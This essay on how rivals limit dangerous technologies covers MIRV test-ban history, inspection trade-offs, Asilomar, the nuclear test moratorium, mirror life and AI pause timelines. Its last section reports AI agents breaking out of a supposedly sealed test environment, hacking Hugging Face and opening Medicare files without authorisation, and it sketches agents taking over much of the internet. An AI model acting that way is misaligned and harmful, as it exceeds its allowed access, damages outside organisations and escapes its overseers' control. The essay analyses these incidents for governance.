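*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises findings by Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas that the American government fed the Soviet Union false information in the late 1960s, implying that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", but say only that it "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet officials already held.

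Their caution seems right. Most of those who have described the programme were civilian scientists without access to the highest-level decisions, so it is unclear how much the false reports influenced the leadership. Prominent biologists gave Soviet leaders another reason to expand the programme by telling them that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapon possible. True information might not have stopped them. According to Alibek, officials still wanted the report on his visit to say that the American programme continued.

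In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had supposed. The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990. According to CISSM (2013), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, when Alibek took the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

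President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop, but senior Russian officials later resumed denying it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because Russia may have kept part of the programme.

### Several warheads on one missile

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allow a single missile to send several warheads to different targets. Suppose destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads. A country with one warhead on each missile would have to fire 2,000 missiles to destroy 1,000 of its rival's, but with three on each it would need only 667. A country could therefore gain a great deal by striking first, which made a crisis more dangerous. The danger was smaller for a country that kept many of its missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

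A country developing MIRVs had to test them in flight, where its rival could observe them. Once deployed, a missile with three warheads looked just like a missile with one. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) quotes Senate testimony by Herbert Scoville, a former CIA science official, who said inspectors would have to open a deployed missile's nose cone or use something like X-rays at close range, with too little notice for anyone to swap the warheads. He doubted that either country would allow this. Senator Edmund Muskie likewise argued in the Congressional Record in 1969 that each country could police a ban on testing by itself, but that a later ban would need detailed inspections.

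The United States held its first MIRV flight test on 16 August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the chance to ban such tests was then lost. President Johnson's government hoped to open arms talks that autumn and had left room for a ban, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days after the test prevented the talks. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more flights within a year.

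In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke called for both countries to suspend testing. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed a broader agreement called "Stop Where We Are", which would freeze the number of launchers and ban both MIRVs and missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s, so that 400 of them would carry 3,200 warheads.

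Nixon would not let Smith present the proposal. When exploratory talks began in November 1969, the American delegation had orders not to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. The following April each side made an offer that the other was almost certain to refuse:

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspections on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
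| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American offer would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had already tested while barring the Soviet Union from testing its own. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing, with a production ban that nobody could check. In a memoir quoted by the Stimson Center, Smith called the mismatch "ingenious and disingenuous".

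American MIRVs entered service in mid-1970, and SALT I did not limit them. Soviet MIRV tests became public knowledge in August 1973. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. According to an official U.S. Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

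Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said at a press briefing on 3 December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

### Whether a ban was available

Kissinger's remark suggests that he had overlooked the consequences, but Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that Kissinger and the other main participants knew full well what would follow. Kissinger later defended the decision in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding while the Soviet Union was building missiles rapidly, and that Soviet negotiators had "ignored our hints" about a ban.

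His last point is hard to reconcile with his own delegation's instructions. Kieninger also finds that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. They wanted to satisfy Congress without getting a ban.

A ban on MIRV flight tests could probably have been verified in 1969, since American intelligence had concluded the previous year that it could detect them. The main complication was that the Soviet Union had already flown the SS-9 missile with three warheads that were not separately aimed. Pentagon officials argued that it might turn these into MIRVs through ground tests that the United States could not detect. The SS-9 never entered service with MIRVs. Soviet planners had a similar worry, because they couldn't know how many flight tests the Americans needed. Each American test therefore made a ban less attractive to them, even while a ban could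 still be verified.

There is less evidence that the Soviet Union would have agreed. In 1964, when it was well behind, it refused a freeze on missile numbers, and a test ban in 1969 would have left it behind in MIRVs. But the ban would also have stopped the American programme, and the Soviet Union wanted limits on missile defences, which Smith was ready to include. Its insistence on testing in 1970 may mean that it was determined to catch up, or that it saw no point in replying seriously to the American offer. Kieninger accepts that nobody knows how it would have responded to Smith's plan. An advisory committee told the American government, in a document held by the National Security Archive, that no American proposal had yet given either country the minimum assurance it needed against cheating.

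So a ban could have been verified, but its terms might not have been acceptable. The White House could easily have found out by asking, but it told its negotiators not to.

Deployment also did less permanent damage to verification than the critics feared. Potter called it a "myth" that the time for a checkable ban had passed, and thought a ban on land-based MIRVs was still practical. Negotiators later found ways to verify limits on MIRVs. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, so nobody had to look inside. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors examine the front ends of selected missiles and count the warheads. But by then each country had thousands more warheads than in 1970, and the treaties only capped or reduced a weapon that a test ban might have kept out of service.

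### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections that could ease fears of cheating because the inspections are themselves dangerous. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

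A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a party gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. It has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection reaches 75 per cent. Suppose also that its rival initially values the agreement at 12 more than an attack, but inspections expose secrets that make an attack more attractive.

| Chance of detection without inspections | Increase in the value of an attack for each extra 10 points of detection | Highest safe chance of detection | Result |
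|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Does not matter | No inspections needed | Agreement without inspections |
| 30% | 2 | 90% | Agreement with inspections |
| 30% | 4 | 60% | No agreement |

In the last row, inspections become dangerous at 60 per cent, well before they can deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed no useful secrets, an agreement would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a cheater would gain no surprise advantage and would only lose the savings from the agreement.

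This proof assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. This assumption is reasonable for a battleship but not for a vaccine plant, which may have the same equipment as a germ-weapons plant. Honest states might therefore accuse each other of cheating even with extensive inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection if inspections revealed the shortage.

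The second case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, although it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that guarded him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They also remembered that Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

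Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, entered the palaces and found no active weapons programmes, but the United States still invaded four months later.

Their third case, the Cold War, includes an example of the trade-off easing. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect any Soviet site at any time to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty used a narrower check at a Soviet plant that made a permitted missile very similar to a banned one. A sensor at the gate measured enough of each missile to tell them apart without revealing the rest of the design.

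The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, so this figure shows how costly the problem can be rather than how often it prevents agreement. The case of biological weapons provides some further support. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that in 1991, after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

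### What satellites restored

Satellites let each country observe its rival without being let in. They had already ended fears of a missile gap, and by SALT I the United States was willing to rely on them instead of on-site inspections. The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check, so they counted silos and submarines rather than missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers.

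Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. It required inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately doubted they could accept themselves. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which made it possible to check the limits. But the Soviet arsenal had also grown relative to the American one, which made the limits easier for Moscow to accept. According to Potter's figures, the United States had 834 intercontinental missiles in mid-1964 and the Soviet Union had 190. By mid-1972 the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union had 1,527.

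Counting only what satellites could see also shifted the competition toward what was not counted. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles. Its 1,000 Minuteman silos then held 2,100 warheads instead of 1,000, while the number of silos, which SALT I limited, had not increased.

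### What keeps a technology inspectable

These cases differ mainly in how large the weapon is, how easily an observer can distinguish it from something permitted, and whether its makers have to test it in the open.

| | Size | Difference from permitted activity | Need for open testing | What an outsider needs to check a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Huge, and years in a shipyard | Obvious | Sea trials | Spies and newspapers |
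| Missile silos | Large and fixed | Obvious | None for the silo itself | Satellites |
| MIRVs in development | Small | Visible in flight | Essential | Radar and other means of watching tests |
| MIRVs in service | Small, and inside a nose cone | None visible from outside | Much reduced | Counting rules or inspection of warheads |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Small enough to move by road | Slight in some cases | Flight tests | Inspectors and a factory sensor |
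| Biological weapons | Laboratories and fermenters | Slight | Limited, and possible at a remote site | Wide access to laboratories and staff |

A large object takes a long time to build, so a rival has time to notice and respond. Inspectors need to see less of an object if it is distinctive. Open testing produces a signal that is hard to hide, but the signal ends once the makers have learned enough to stop testing.

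In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that agreement on technologies with both civilian and military uses is hardest when the two uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look in many places, and each visit may expose something unrelated to the agreement.

Competitors can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting an earlier and more visible step. Coe and Vaynman give nuclear weapons as an example. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce the explosive material are few, large and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller job that many military bases could do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on producing the material is therefore much easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs.

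States can also appoint a third party that reports only whether each of them is complying. This works only if they trust it to keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason not to trust the United Nations teams after the CIA infiltrated them.

Whether leaders accept inspections depends on how much they think they would lose by what inspectors would see, as well as on the technology. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union's change of mind about inspections in the 1980s fits this argument. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, its political leaders concluded that the armed forces resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but of little military use to the United States.

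## Halts agreed before the harm was observed

Competitors who wait for proof of harm may stop too late. If they stop earlier, they give up likely gains because of a danger nobody has yet seen. Scientists and governments have stopped early several times, and economists have worked out when it is worth doing.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible projects, such as developing wilderness. The usual comparison of expected costs and benefits makes these projects look better than they are, because it leaves out what people could learn by waiting. People who preserve a forest this year can still fell it next year, but they can't undo felling it. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in 1974. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information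 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a project would earn 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 60. Building it now has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −2, so a sensible owner would not build. Now suppose a year of study would reveal whether the project is dangerous. The study has an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safe, in which case the owner would build and earn 10. If money a year from now is worth 0.9 times as much as money today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2.

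A rival can destroy most of this value. Suppose two competitors are considering the same project. If it is dangerous, both lose 60 as soon as either of them builds it. Anyone who builds in the first year earns 10, but a competitor that waits while its rival builds earns nothing. If the rival builds with probability *q*, waiting is worth

7.2(1 − *q*) − 12*q* = 7.2 − 19.2*q*

Building is still worth −2, whatever the rival does. Once *q* exceeds about 0.48, not building is worth even less, so each competitor does better by building even though it expects a loss.

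Neither has any reason to cheat, since building while the other waits is worth −2 instead of 7.2. They build only because each fears that the other will, so credible promises to wait could save them both. How credible the promises have to be depends on the prize:

| Gain from building in the first year | Highest chance of the rival building at which waiting is still better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
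| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 40 | 2% |

If the gain is above about 43, each competitor builds immediately, even if it is sure that its rival will wait. Halts based on theory should therefore be easiest when the gain is small, so a successful halt is more impressive if the competitors had a lot to gain.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to move genes into bacteria by a method that many laboratories could copy.

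In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had fallen ill from such work, and the letter described the hazards as potential.

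About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that might be more dangerous, which in some cases meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most hazardous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. ORF Middle East traces the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide to Asilomar.

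The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that scientists had kept to it everywhere. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this is hard to prove, but scientists would have gained little by cheating. Academic biologists compete for credit, and they have to publish their work to claim it. They also depended on a few funding bodies that could cut them off. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. The group destroyed the results, but the journal *Science* reported the breach later that year.

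These pressures had no effect on people who did not want to publish. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was adding genetic engineering to its secret biological weapons programme. The academic rivals who joined Berg's pause gave up a few months of work on a narrow set of experiments and could continue their other work.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In the 1950s scientists could measure radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in soil, milk and children's teeth, but the cancers it might cause among the general public were still a prediction. Public alarm grew after the Castle Bravo test of 1954, and by the end of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had each announced a suspension and stopped testing, without a treaty.

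The halt lasted almost three years. Aircraft could easily detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting its debris thousands of miles away, but small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had agreed on a network of roughly 170 monitoring stations, but new American data soon suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. An American physicist also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavern would muffle the shock. Negotiations for a treaty stalled, partly over how many inspections each country would accept.

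The competitors also disagreed about what counted as a test. American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and their government decided that these experiments did not break the moratorium. France had never joined the moratorium, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

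At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would start testing again, and did so within two days. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have been preparing for months. The United States, which was less ready, tested underground within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

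News of the first explosion spread much faster than news of the preparations. The moratorium covered tests but not weapon design, manufacture or preparation, so either side could get ready to resume testing without breaking it. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had no inspections, but it was relatively easy to police because it banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect them from outside. Underground tests remained legal. Countries had to give three months' notice to withdraw. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

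The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union and the United States each carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after 1963, which let them keep improving their weapons with much less harm to their own people. The earlier moratorium, which also covered underground tests, did not last.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things build proteins mostly from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA twists to the right. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* puts the possibility at least a decade away. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) gives estimates of 10 to 30 years.

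In December 2024, prominent scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might spread with little to stop them. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape and might not respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not infect or eat mirror bacteria, and most antibiotics would probably not work. The scientists wrote, as quoted by SBS, that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had once considered making such organisms a long-term goal.

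A 299-page technical report supported the warning, but nobody has observed the harm. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, nobody can confirm some of the risks without making the organism. Waiting therefore provides less information than it did in the example at the start of this section. Scientists can study how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, but that may not show whether a mirror bacterium would spread.

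The halt seems to be holding so far. Ireland writes that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research.

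The American policy relies more on declarations than on inspections, as the rules after Asilomar did. Scientists applying for federal money must declare whether their work falls into a prohibited category, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If work unexpectedly falls into a prohibited category, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that receive federal money must also report dangerous work that somebody else funds. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, and neither does any binding international agreement.

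Most people who have studied mirror life see little reason to build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. In the waiting example, if the gain is zero, building is never better than waiting, however likely the rival is to build. A country's own mirror bacterium would not protect it from somebody else's, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States clearly commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

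The steps towards mirror life are more tempting. Mirror molecules can last longer in the body than natural ones, and doctors already use etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, to treat some dialysis patients. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. If scientists combined the two lines of work, they might get most of the way to a mirror cell without setting out to make one.

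NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants scientists and security experts to define which advances would bring anyone too close to creating a living organism, but they have not agreed where to draw the line. An early limit would sacrifice useful medicines, while a late one would leave less time between a breach and the creation of the organism. Any limit will be tested when a laboratory has something to gain by crossing it.

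### Technologies that people gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often this kind of restraint happens, because dangerous weapons are easier to remember than weapons that nobody built. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, although he says many need further investigation.

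*Paths Untaken* lists ten groups of technologies that people deliberately left unbuilt or abandoned. At least seven of them include something from a military rivalry:

| Technology | What the competitors stood to gain |
|---|---|
| Bombs of 10 gigatons | Little, because no target needed one so large |
| Radiological weapons, or "death dust" | Little that other weapons could not do better |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Less and less, as long-range missiles improved |
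| Copper needles in orbit, to reflect radio signals | Little once communications satellites worked |
| Exotic nuclear missiles and space-based missile defences | Doubtful, since some designs did not work and others duplicated existing weapons |
| Biological weapons | Possibly a lot, but the Soviet Union continued after the United States stopped |
| National nuclear weapons programmes | A great deal |

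In the first five cases, a government had good reasons to stop even if it ignored the danger, so these cases are poor evidence that competitors can give up a valuable prize. Several other cases in Maas's survey were hardly races. For example, the Tokugawa shoguns could restrict firearms in Japan for 250 years partly because they had already defeated their rivals. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to petrol cars' masculine image and appeal for touring, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

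The nuclear programmes are much better evidence. Maas counts between 31 and 38 that governments undertook or considered, and they abandoned most of them. Many of the countries that did so had a powerful ally to protect them, so they gave up less than it seems. Others stopped under pressure from abroad or after a change of government.

Argentina and Brazil are a closer example of a halt between rivals. Both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each worried that the other wanted a bomb. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. Neither had built a bomb, so they had less to dismantle and could stop before either had a decisive lead.

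Maas accepts that the motives for abandoning a technology are often hard to establish, and that the record does not provide a blueprint for restraining AI. Several of the abandoned technologies would have taken years of work to earn anything, whereas companies can sell AI systems at each stage of development. Still, he points out that some governments stopped because of treaties, public pressure or concern about risk. His survey is good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but it contains few cases in which every serious competitor gave up something very valuable.

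The research group AI Impacts looked specifically for large prizes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What a competitor loses by holding back alone |
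|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Little, since anyone's cooling would affect everyone |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Cheaper power, but little security against a rival |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | A head start, but the same ethical rules restrain rivals |

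Only vaccine development appears to have been a race in the relevant sense, a separate judgement recorded in the final column. Even there, ethics committees and regulators held back all the companies under their authority, so none of those companies had to trust its competitors to stop.

The totals also overstate anyone's incentive to proceed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. A vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but might have earned Pfizer little more. The same post argues that social norms can still be powerful, especially when regulators enforce them. A company that had secretly infected volunteers would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence.

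### The cost of stopping too early

If a warning turns out to be wrong, people will have given up the benefits of a technology for nothing. How likely a danger must be to justify waiting depends on how long it takes to learn the truth. With the same gain of 10, possible loss of 60 and annual discount factor of 0.9, and no rival, these are the thresholds:

| Time needed to find out | Chance of danger above which waiting is better than building now |
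|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% |
| 5 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| Never | 17% |

An alarm could be false 49 times out of 50 and still justify a one-year pause, but a ten-year pause would need much better evidence. Competitors will accept a short pause on weaker evidence, so advocates of a halt can gain as much from finishing the study sooner as from strengthening the case for danger.

Recombinant DNA now looks much less dangerous than Berg's letter suggested. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment, and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines, and human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter and later regretted it. But the general pause had lasted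 only seven months, and the rules that followed let scientists investigate the danger safely. Given what the signatories knew in 1974, the short delay was a reasonable precaution.

Other restrictions last much longer. AI Impacts argues that regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well, and hardly anyone blames them for benefits that never arrive. This gives them more reason to continue a restriction than to end it, even if the evidence has changed.

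A restriction can also prevent the learning that would justify lifting it. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Companies then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, which made nuclear power harder to defend. Research on cooling the planet is in a worse position, because opponents block small experiments partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the technology is safe, which nobody can do without experiments. Critics of the new American restrictions on biological research have a similar worry, and experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated work on pathogens could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

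Two economic models of AI adoption disagree about this kind of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but may prove disastrous. In their model, society learns about the danger over time and should adopt the technology gradually at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster. If the damage from a disaster would be proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there would be more to lose. Companies that do not pay for all the damage adopt it too quickly.

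*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) shows that faster adoption can be safer if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use the technology, because delaying adoption then also delays the discovery. This is particularly true if people can reverse the adoption.

The waiting example can illustrate both positions. Suppose study alone would reveal nothing, but a trial at one-tenth of full scale would show whether the project was safe. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the trial is worth 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. It also gives an 80 per cent chance of earning the remaining 9 a year later, which is worth 6.48 today. The whole plan is worth 6.28, while waiting without a trial is worth nothing.

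Now suppose that even a small trial could cause the full loss of 60, as the release of a single self-replicating organism might. The trial is then worth 1 − 12, or −11, and the whole plan is worth −4.52. Gans's argument is therefore strong for harms that grow with use but much weaker for a disaster that one laboratory could start. It also weakens as a technology becomes harder to reverse.

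## Detection, decision and delay in AI development

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, systems that do long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but thought a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. The companies therefore had harm feedback while the harm was still small, and the dates show how quickly they acted.

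### From the first sign to the pause

The chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack begins in May, when agents started communicating with one another in ways the company had not expected. In early July agents caused an outage in OpenAI's systems, but the testing continued. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions across the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, and the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in a few days later without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents. OpenAI took ten days to inform Hugging Face, according to the headline of James (2026), *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

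The agents went unnoticed partly because OpenAI had disabled some safeguards in the test environment to see what the models could really do. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. A realistic test may require removing safeguards that restrain a model, but it is less clear why it would require removing those that only monitor it.

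OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for getting results. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, so the work had stopped before rivals could have known.

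Reports of other incidents took longer to arrive. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until 10 September. Intrusions by Google's Gemini models in May were not confirmed until September. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

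The table includes two delays in news about the companies' progress, as well as delays in news of harm:

| From | To | Delay | Growth in that time if capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate unexpectedly, May | OpenAI identifies the July attackers, 20 July | 50–80 days | 33–58% |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | 9 days | 5% |
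| OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | 29 days | 18% |
| Agent opens Medicare files, 18 June | Australian government hears, 10 September | 84 days | 61% |
| Gemini intrusions, May | Confirmation, September | About 4 months | About 100% |
| OpenAI resumes training, 1 October | OpenAI discloses this, 23 October | 22 days | 13% |
| Outside evaluators begin to study Anthropic's pace, 12 August | They publish, 5 November | 85 days | 62% |

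OpenAI's August pause came no more than 109 days after the first signs in May. Most of that delay came before 20 July, so the company could have saved more time by recognising in May what the agents were doing than by deciding instantly in July.

OpenAI was much quicker in September. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, so the pause must have begun on about the day of the incident. A company that is already watching for trouble can evidently stop within a day or so. But OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, so a rival that had matched the pause and waited for news would have paused for three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

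### What a four-month doubling measures

The growth figures in the table use the doubling time for AI models' time horizons that Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported in mid-2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. If the model succeeds on 50% of its attempts at tasks that take people four hours, its time horizon is four hours.

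A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. A model that can spend eight hours preparing tax returns may be harmless, while one that can spend ten minutes finding a way into a hospital's computers is dangerous. Danger also depends on what a system tends to do, what it can reach and how many copies are running. A thousand agents with a one-hour horizon, sharing what they learn, might do more damage than one agent with a ten-hour horizon. The 50% success rate used to measure time horizons would be poor for an accountant, but it is excellent for an attacker who can keep trying.

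Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the July attackers could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the time horizon doubles every four months, such agents would by then handle tasks about three to eight times as long. His damage estimate comes from his judgement about what the agents would do, because it can't be derived from the time horizon.

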